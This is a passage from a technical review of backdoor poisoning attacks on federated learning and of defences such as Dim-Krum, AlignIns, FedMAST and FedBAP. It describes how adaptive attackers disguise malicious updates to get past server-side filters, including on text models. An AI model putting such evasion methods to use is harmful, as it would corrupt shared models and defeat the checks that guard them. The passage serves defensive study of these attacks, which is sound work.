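Zhang, Su and Sun tested four attacks on four text datasets, with one malicious client among ten. On average, the backdoor succeeded 18.4% of the time under Dim-Krum, compared with 53.7% under Krum and 94.4% under averaging. Clean accuracy under Dim-Krum was 84.6%, about two points lower than under averaging.

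The attack that was hardest to defend against used a complete sentence as the trigger. Its success rate was 22% when Dim-Krum compared 0.1% of the parameters, 48% with 1%, 89% with 10%, and 99.9% with all of them. Selection was therefore essential, but the defense also needed added noise and a memory of earlier rounds. The backdoor succeeded 64% of the time without the noise and 53% without the memory.

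Success rates also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 10 to 20 points, because the backdoor mostly failed when Dim-Krum found the malicious client and mostly worked otherwise. An attacker who limited the relative backdoor strength gained almost nothing, with success rates of about 15%. Zhang, Su and Sun suggest that the noise overwhelms changes too small for the filter to detect.

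In the Dim-Krum tests, poisoning a rare word's vector still succeeded 81% of the time under the median, although the median had stopped this attack in Yoo and Kwak's tests. The discrepancy is hard to explain, and it means Dim-Krum's advantage over the median may be smaller than its own tests suggest, at least for this attack.

Dim-Krum was much weaker on heterogeneous data, where the backdoor's average success rate rose to 57%. On such data, honest clients also differ strongly on some parameters, so large differences no longer distinguish the attacker. Dim-Krum was also weaker against more attackers. With four malicious clients out of ten, the backdoor succeeded 54% of the time on evenly distributed data.

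### Comparing signs on the largest changes

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, use signs to decide which clients to reject. Their defence, AlignIns, first finds the majority sign $p_j$ for every parameter. It then takes the 30% of parameters that client $i$ changed most, $T_i$, and computes the share on which the client agrees with the majority:

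$$a_i = \frac{\text{number of } j \in T_i \text{ with } \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{i,j}) = p_j}{\text{number of parameters in } T_i}$$

Small changes are left out because their signs are weak evidence of what a client is trying to learn. A second score measures how closely the direction of the whole update matches that of the current model's parameters. The server rejects a client if either score is more than one standard deviation from the median, so unusually high agreement also leads to rejection. It then shortens any remaining update longer than the median length and averages the results.

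With four malicious clients out of 20 and evenly distributed CIFAR-10 images, AlignIns held a patch trigger, a split trigger and Neurotoxin to an average success rate of 2.2%. Its clean accuracy was 88.6%, less than a percentage point below that of averaging. The robust learning rate held the same attacks to an average of 2.9%, but its clean accuracy was only 79.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the robust learning rate failed against several of the attacks, while AlignIns kept the success rate of every attack below 1%.

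Xu and colleagues overstate AlignIns's advantage over the robust learning rate on CIFAR-10. They report that models trained with the robust learning rate classified only 35.9% of triggered images correctly, but the individual results in their table average 75.3%. This reduces the gap from about fifty points to about ten.

Heterogeneous data again made detection harder. Xu and colleagues tested the parts of AlignIns separately against the patch trigger on CIFAR-10.

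| Parts used | Success rate, even data | Success rate, heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Whole-update direction | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both, then shortening long updates | 2.4% | 1.7% |

On heterogeneous data, the sign test alone barely helped, and the backdoor still succeeded almost half the time until AlignIns also shortened long updates. The success rate also depended on how many parameters the sign test used, but it didn't rise or fall steadily with that number. With both scores and no shortening, the backdoor succeeded 47% of the time when the sign test used the largest 30% of changes, 78% with the largest 50%, and 62% with the largest 70%.

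#### Later tests of AlignIns

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) tested AlignIns against three attacks for 200 rounds on mildly heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, with ten clients per round. The first attack aligned the malicious update with honest ones layer by layer. The second, 3DFed, gave the malicious clients different roles and used noise and decoys to mislead the server. The third split the trigger among clients.

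| Attack | Malicious clients per round | Attack success rate | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer alignment | 3 | 100% | 53.8% | 65.2% |
| 3DFed | 3 | 99.0% | 28.1% | 51.8% |
| Split trigger | 4 | 90.2% | 18.9% | 54.0% |

Against layer-by-layer alignment, AlignIns accepted malicious updates more often than honest ones. Malicious clients sent 30% of the updates but about 40% of those that passed the filter. The guarantee for AlignIns requires that fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. The split-trigger test did not meet this condition, but the other two tests did.

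The limit of one standard deviation may cause the high rate of false rejections. If honest scores followed a normal distribution and the two scores were independent, that limit would reject about 53% of honest updates, close to what Subramanian and colleagues observed. A wider limit would keep more honest clients but also admit more malicious ones.

An attacker can also target the sign test. Fenaux and colleagues argue that a client can take the parameters it changed most and retrain them on honest data until the signs of their changes match those in honest updates.

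Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, try to make the sign test steadier by using earlier rounds. When the server works out the majority sign for a parameter, it counts the result of each recent round as one extra vote. It also combines each client's current signs with that client's earlier ones, so a single noisy round matters less. The same smoothing might help a malicious client that behaved honestly at first.

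### The cost to honest clients with unusual data

All four methods treat disagreement as evidence of an attack, so they can penalise honest clients whose data differ from others'. The robust learning rate penalises small groups most. In the handwriting tests, about 34 clients took part in each round and the threshold was 7. If only five clients have data that affect a parameter, and all five agree while the rest send zero, the margin is 5. This is below the threshold, so the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the five clients' updates.

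The invariant aggregator would leave that parameter unchanged, which is less harmful, but the model still couldn't learn from the five clients. In the Twitter tests, with 15 clients and $\tau = 0.6$, at least ten clients had to agree before a parameter could change. That may explain some of the lost accuracy, since many words appear in only a few people's tweets.

The next table compares clean accuracy on heterogeneous data during an attack. The rows come from different tasks and models, so only the difference within each row is meaningful.

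| Defence and task | Averaging | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Robust learning rate, handwriting | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| Robust learning rate, Twitter | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| Invariant aggregator, Twitter | 72.2% | 68.7% |
| Invariant aggregator, CIFAR-10 | 67.9% | 67.7% |
| Dim-Krum, four text tasks | 85.4% | 78.3% |

Xu and colleagues compared AlignIns with the robust learning rate on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, with 20 of 100 clients taking part in each round. Clean accuracy was 79.5% with AlignIns and 41.6% with the robust learning rate. They give no matching figure for averaging.

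Dim-Krum and AlignIns affect honest clients differently, because they discard everything a rejected client learned in that round. With one attacker among ten clients, Dim-Krum drops at least three honest updates every round. Its memory of earlier rounds probably makes it drop the same honest clients repeatedly.

Subramanian and colleagues measured this kind of repeated exclusion in their own defence, FedMAST, which combines many measurements of each update with the client's history. In one test with strongly heterogeneous data, FedMAST rejected 83% of the updates from five honest clients and 19% of those from the other honest clients. The five did not have especially unusual mixtures of classes, so an operator could not have picked them out from their labels. Clean accuracy fell by only half a point between the start of the attack and the final round, so an operator watching accuracy would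 hardly have noticed that the model had nearly stopped learning from these five clients.

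## Do whole-update checks or combined defences hold against an adaptive attacker?

A coordinate-wise median ignores which values came from the same client. Whole-update rules use that information, so they can expose an attack that looks harmless one parameter at a time. Suppose honest updates vary independently around their mean in each of a million parameters, with standard deviation $s$. Two malicious clients' updates vary in the same way, but both clients add the same pattern of shifts, $+0.3s$ or $-0.3s$ for each parameter. No single value looks odd, but measured from the honest mean, the two malicious updates have a cosine similarity of about 0.08, while the similarity between two honest updates typically differs from zero by only about 0.001. This difference is harder to interpret when data are heterogeneous, because honest clients with similar data also send updates that differ from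 the mean in similar ways.

### A large change in one parameter

Rules based on distance have the opposite weakness. As El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, pointed out, the distance between two long vectors can hide a large change in one coordinate. In the same million-parameter example, two honest updates typically lie about $1{,}414s$ apart. A malicious client that can estimate the honest mean sends that mean with one parameter shifted by $500s$. Its distance from an honest update is then about

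$$\sqrt{10^6 s^2 + (500s)^2} \approx 1{,}118\,s$$

The malicious update is closer to every honest update than the honest updates are to one another. Krum adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, so it would choose the malicious one, and the shared model would receive the whole $500s$. A median would discard that value.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of rule in Bulyan. With $n$ clients, $m$ of them malicious, Bulyan first runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time, until it has selected $n-2m$ updates. For each parameter, it then averages the $n-4m$ selected values closest to their median. It needs at least $4m+3$ clients, so fewer than a quarter can be malicious. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan against attacks that ruin the model, not against backdoors.

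Bulyan blocks the $500s$ shift, but small coordinated shifts can pass both of its steps. In the attack by Baruch and colleagues, 12 of 51 workers sent identical updates close to the honest mean. These updates lack the random variation of honest ones, so Krum probably selects all 12. The malicious share then rises from 24% of all updates to 44% of the 27 selected. The second step averages only three values per parameter, and if the honest values are normally distributed, all three will usually be malicious. The average then shifts by the full $0.2s$. This is consistent with the attack's 84.3% success rate on CIFAR-10, which is slightly higher than under the trimmed mean alone.

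### An update that agrees on one axis and attacks on another

FLTrust weights each client's rescaled update by its cosine similarity to the server's own reference update. Wang, Koyejo and colleagues show with a two-dimensional example that a malicious client can get a high weight by matching the reference on one axis, and use that weight to push a malicious change along the other. The numbers below are invented to illustrate their argument.

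| | First axis | Second axis | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and honest update | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Malicious update | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average | −0.12 | 0.91 | – |

The malicious client agrees with the reference on the second axis, where honest training pushes hard, and reverses the result on the first axis, where honest training pushes weakly. Wang and colleagues prove that a successful malicious update exists whenever the honest push along the first axis is at most about 31% of the update's length.

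More honest clients make the attack harder. Let $g$ be the honest push along the first axis when every update has length 1. At the best angle, the malicious client contributes $(1-g)/2$ in the opposite direction after weighting. Against nine honest clients that all match the reference, it wins if

$$\frac{1-g}{2} > 9g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g < \frac{1}{19}$$

or about 5%. In a large model, an attacker can look for a direction in which honest clients push even less than that, such as one in the flat regions that edge-case triggers exploit.

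FLTrust gave mixed results in Wang and colleagues' tests with edge-case triggers, as did the other whole-update rules. The table gives attack success rates.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Twitter | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 71.7% | 44.0% | 99.9% |
| Krum | 27.5% | 76.6% | 99.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 92.3% | 65.6% | 99.9% |
| Geometric median | 85.3% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| FLTrust | 57.4% | 47.3% | 33.3% |

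Multi-Krum and the geometric median let more of the backdoor through than averaging did on both CIFAR-10 and Twitter. Krum's 27.5% on CIFAR-10 does not count as a successful defence, because its clean accuracy was only 14.0%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Krum had done much better against the aircraft-engine backdoor, so its results depend heavily on the task. None of these attackers had adapted to the rule they were attacking.

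### Pairing a filter with fine-tuning

Fenaux and colleagues argue that any single type of defence leaves an opening for an adaptive attacker. Their theory, which they call Hammer and Anvil, classifies attacks by how far malicious updates deviate from honest ones on average:

$$\delta = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{mean honest update}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{mean malicious update}]\,\big\|$$

The anvil is a filter or robust average. It works best against large deviations, because an update far from the honest majority is easy to reject or limit. The hammer is fine-tuning, in which the server trains the combined model further on a small clean dataset. Fine-tuning can overwrite a weak backdoor, but removing a strong one may require weight changes large enough to reduce accuracy on clean data.

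Suppose a filter stops every deviation above $\delta_1$ and fine-tuning removes every backdoor whose deviation is below $\delta_2$. If $\delta_2$ is smaller than $\delta_1$, an attacker can aim for a deviation between them, which neither defence is guaranteed to stop. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences have $\delta_2 \geq \delta_1$, which would leave no such gap.

The theory uses only distance, which is a major simplification. Changes of equal length can differ enormously in their effect on a triggered input, so a single pair of thresholds is unlikely to hold for every backdoor. The claim that large deviations always fail is also more accurate for filters that reject updates than for rules that only limit their influence. Fenaux and colleagues themselves defeated a median-based rule by making the malicious updates far longer than any honest one.

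#### An attacker who sees every honest update

The attacker in these tests reads every honest update and knows the server's rule and its settings. A real attacker would rarely know this much, but a defence that withstands this one should also withstand weaker ones.

The attacker adapts the attack to the defence. Against Krum, the attacker mixes the malicious update with the honest mean and searches for the most malicious mixture that Krum still selects. Against norm clipping, the attacker scales the update to exactly the permitted length. Against fine-tuning, the attacker enlarges the malicious updates to plant a backdoor too strong to remove safely. Against Multi-Metrics, a filter that scores updates by two measures of distance and one of direction, the attacker trains its updates to lower their own scores and raise those of honest clients. This is possible because each score depends on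 comparisons with the other updates.

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences and ran them against seven. All seven defences failed with between one and four malicious clients out of 20. The researchers did not run the attacks on the other six defences, including AlignIns, but argue that they should work because these defences rely on similar principles or contain a part that has already failed.

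The next table shows how many malicious clients it took to break each defence on CIFAR-10, with the attack success rate in brackets. Fenaux and colleagues appear to count a defence as broken when that rate exceeds 50%.

| Filter | Filter alone | Filter with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (99.6%) | 1 (87.5%) |
| Norm clipping | 1 (90.5%) | 4 (67.9%) |
| Krum | 1 (97.3%) | Not broken by 8 (26.9%) |
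| Median of means | 2 (99.8%) | 2 (84.7%) |
| Repeated median of means | 2 (99.8%) | 2 (94.3%) |
| FLAME | 2 (55.6%) | Not broken by 8 (13.7%) |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 (98.9%) | Not broken by 8 (35.5%) |

Fenaux and colleagues tested only one kind of coordinate-wise rule, the median of means, and not the ordinary median or the trimmed mean. The median of means takes the median of group averages, and a repeated version does this ten times with different groups and averages the results. Two malicious clients were enough to break either version, even with fine-tuning.

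Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics held once the server added fine-tuning, and all three can exclude a client's update completely. Norm clipping and the two versions of the median of means failed even with fine-tuning, and all three let every client influence the result. Complete exclusion may keep the backdoor weak enough for fine-tuning to remove, but six combinations are too few to establish this.

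The successful combinations didn't fully remove the backdoor. With eight malicious clients, the model still assigned the attacker's label to more than a third of triggered images under Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning. The attack's success rate under the three combinations ranged from 12.6% to 37.9% on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data and from 11.7% to 37.1% on handwritten digits. With eight malicious clients, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy from 80.1% to 74.9% for FLAME and from 79.9% to 76.0% for Krum, but raised it by one percentage point for Multi-Metrics.

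The main reason for caution is that the combined defences may not have been tested against the best attacks. Fenaux and colleagues argue that an optimal attack on the filter alone must also be optimal when fine-tuning is added, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation the filter will accept. This is true only if the size of the deviation alone determines whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. An attacker could instead simulate fine-tuning during its own training and look for a backdoor that survives it with a deviation of the same size. Fenaux and colleagues do not report testing such an attack.

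#### The server's clean data

In the main tests, the server fine-tunes on 2,000 clean images, which is 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set and slightly less than the average client's 2,400 images. Using more images brought little improvement. The fine-tuning starts with large training steps, and Fenaux and colleagues had to limit the size of each one because the model's weights otherwise grew out of control.

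The server can't measure the backdoor's success rate, so it needs another way to decide when to stop fine-tuning. In these tests, keeping the version with the highest clean accuracy worked well. But the clean images came from the same distribution as the clients' data, and a server may find such images hard to get when the clients' data are private.

### Looking for traces in an update's structure

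FedMAST combines several kinds of evidence and doesn't require clean data on the server. Subramanian and colleagues expect that an attacker who suppresses one sign of tampering will often make another more visible. For example, a malicious client might keep its whole update at a normal length but concentrate the change in the last few layers.

The server computes 22 measurements of each update, including its length, its direction and how the change is distributed among the layers. Three tests use these measurements:

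- The first compares a client with the others in the same round.
- The second looks at pairs of related measurements, such as the distance from past updates and the size of the change in a late layer.
- The third compares the client with updates that the server accepted in earlier rounds.

FedMAST's server normally rejects a client that fails at least two tests. A separate test checks over several rounds whether the changes within a client's layers gradually become concentrated in a few patterns or spread over many. This catches slow drift that looks normal in any single round. If a round still looks suspicious, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the accepted updates and leaves those updates out of its history. Like Bulyan, FedMAST applies a coordinate-wise rule after selecting complete updates.

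Subramanian and colleagues tested it on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data with ten clients per round. The table gives average attack success rates over the last 100 of 200 rounds.

| Attack | Malicious clients per round | Comparison | FedMAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement trained to avoid detection | 1 | Trimmed mean: 85.7% | 2.6% |
| Neurotoxin | 1 | Trimmed mean: 94.4% | 1.1% |
| Poisoned critical layers | 1 | Multi-Krum: 100% | 1.0% |
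| Layer-by-layer alignment | 3 | FLAME: 94.7% | 1.6% |
| Split trigger | 4 | FLAME: 89.5% | 0.9% |
| 3DFed | 3 | FLAME: 85.3% | 1.2% |

The trimmed mean had nearly stopped Neurotoxin in the 50-round test by Qin and colleagues. It may have failed here because the attack lasted longer, though the models and the attackers' participation also differed.

Each part of FedMAST catches different attacks. The test for gradual drift flagged 89% of the malicious updates in the layer-by-layer alignment attack, while no other test flagged more than 1.8%. Without the drift test, that attack's success rate rose from 1.2% to 24.1%. Detection also weakened with more attackers. When five of the ten clients were malicious, the same attack's success rate averaged 8.2% and reached 14.3% in the final round.

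#### An attack adapted to FedMAST

Subramanian and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, CovertLayers, which poisons the critical layers and then disguises the changes. The attacker trains models on honest data to estimate what normal updates look like, then mixes values from these estimates into the malicious layers. It also adds noise elsewhere so the change looks less concentrated, and adjusts the whole update's length and direction. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Multi-Krum and 26.2% against FLAME, but less than 1% against FedMAST, which rejected every malicious update.

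This is weaker evidence than the result suggests, because the tests that CovertLayers was supposed to evade still flagged at least 99.5% of its updates, about the same share as for the original attack on critical layers. The attacker also couldn't see the current honest updates or the server's thresholds and records, unlike the attacker in the tests by Fenaux and colleagues. Subramanian and colleagues leave attacks aimed directly at the drift test for later work, along with attackers who return under new identities to erase their history.

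The main tests also gave FedMAST a record of 50 earlier rounds without any attack, which is a kind of clean reference even though it contains no training data. In one test without that record, a malicious client was active from the first round. FedMAST accepted its updates in the first two rounds, when the backdoor reached about 20%, and then rejected all 98 later ones. But a more patient attacker might behave honestly until the server had built up a history.

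### Training clients against substitute triggers

A defence can also change how clients train instead of trying to identify malicious updates. In *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), clients search the shared model for a possible trigger and then train the model to ignore it.

For each class, a client looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that class to most images. In a backdoored model, the attacker's target class should need an unusually small patch, because the model already responds to the trigger. The server averages the clients' patch locations and keeps the pixels with an average of at least 0.5. Each client then fills this area with a pattern that strongly disturbs the model's internal representation of an image, and trains the model to give the correct label despite the pattern.

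This training has less effect as the model learns to resist the pattern, so the server gradually increases the training's weight. Without that increase, a fixed-patch backdoor succeeded 97.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the complete method. The exact pattern mattered much less, since a random pattern in the same area gave a success rate of 2.3%.

The next table shows attack success rates on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, averaged over the last 20 of 200 rounds. A tenth of the clients were malicious, and FedBAP started in round 100. The last column gives clean accuracy in the fixed-patch test.

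| Defence | Fixed patch | Critical layers | A3FL | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 97.9% | 91.3% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Krum | 1.3% | 94.0% | 10.4% | 44.0% |
| FLTrust | 88.6% | 29.3% | 100% | 77.9% |
| FLAME | 93.4% | 95.6% | 100% | 78.0% |
| FedBAP | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 90.0% |

FedBAP's higher clean accuracy may partly come from extra training. In each round, its clients made ten passes over their data with the pattern, on top of the usual two without it. A version without the adjustable weight or the optimised pattern failed to stop the backdoor but still raised clean accuracy to 88.6%, which supports this explanation.

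When Yan and colleagues increased the malicious share to as much as 40%, FedBAP kept all three attacks below 6%. However, they made the weight grow faster for the two more sophisticated attacks, and an operator wouldn't know which attack to prepare for. Under A3FL with 40% malicious clients, slower growth let the backdoor return, while growth faster than they chose reduced clean accuracy.

Yan and colleagues report no attack adapted to FedBAP. One obvious adaptation would be a trigger without a fixed location, such as an unusual type of aeroplane, because a search for a small patch is unlikely to reproduce it. Wang, Koyejo and colleagues make this objection to reconstructing triggers in general. In their edge-case test on CIFAR-10, FLIP, an earlier defence that reconstructs triggers, reduced the backdoor's success rate from 71.7% to 25.0%.

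Malicious clients could also interfere with the search. If 40% of clients reported empty patch locations, the honest clients' values for a pixel would have to average at least 0.83 for the server to keep it. If the honest clients' searches disagreed slightly, the pixels the server kept might then fail to cover the real trigger.

### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that most of these defences need to examine. In a simple version, two clients agree on a large random number $r$ for each parameter. One client adds $r to its value and the other subtracts $r$ from its own. The server can't read either original value, but $r$ cancels when the server adds the two results together.

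Averaging still works because it needs only the sum, but a median can't be calculated from the sum alone. For example, 1, 2 and 3 have the same sum as 0, 0 and 6, but their medians are 2 and 0. The sum also doesn't show how far apart the updates are or which directions they point in, so Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics have the same problem. FedMAST needs even more information, because it must also recognise each client from one round to the next.

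Norm clipping is easier to combine with secure aggregation. Each client can shorten its own update and send the server a zero-knowledge proof that its length is within the limit, without revealing the values. Fenaux and colleagues note that this is efficient enough to make clipping attractive for such systems. But clipping was among the weakest filters in their tests, and a single malicious client defeated it. The geometric median can also run under secure aggregation, but it did worse than averaging against the edge-case backdoors on CIFAR-10 and Twitter.

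A compromise is to hide the updates only within groups. The server sees each group's sum and takes the median of the group averages, much as in the median of means. Larger groups give clients more privacy but leave the server fewer values to compare, and one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's average. The attack with two clients out of 20 shows that such a rule can still let a backdoor through.

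Fine-tuning avoids the conflict because it uses only the combined model, but on its own it failed against one malicious client. FedBAP should also be compatible, because its server needs only averages of the clients' updates, patch locations and training errors.

Another option is to compute the filter on hidden values. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) and *Giskard* (2026) aim to combine privacy with robust aggregation. Comparing hidden numbers generally takes more computation and communication than adding them, so medians require a lot of both in models with millions of parameters. Even a perfect protocol would return the ordinary median, so malicious changes small enough to pass that median would still pass.
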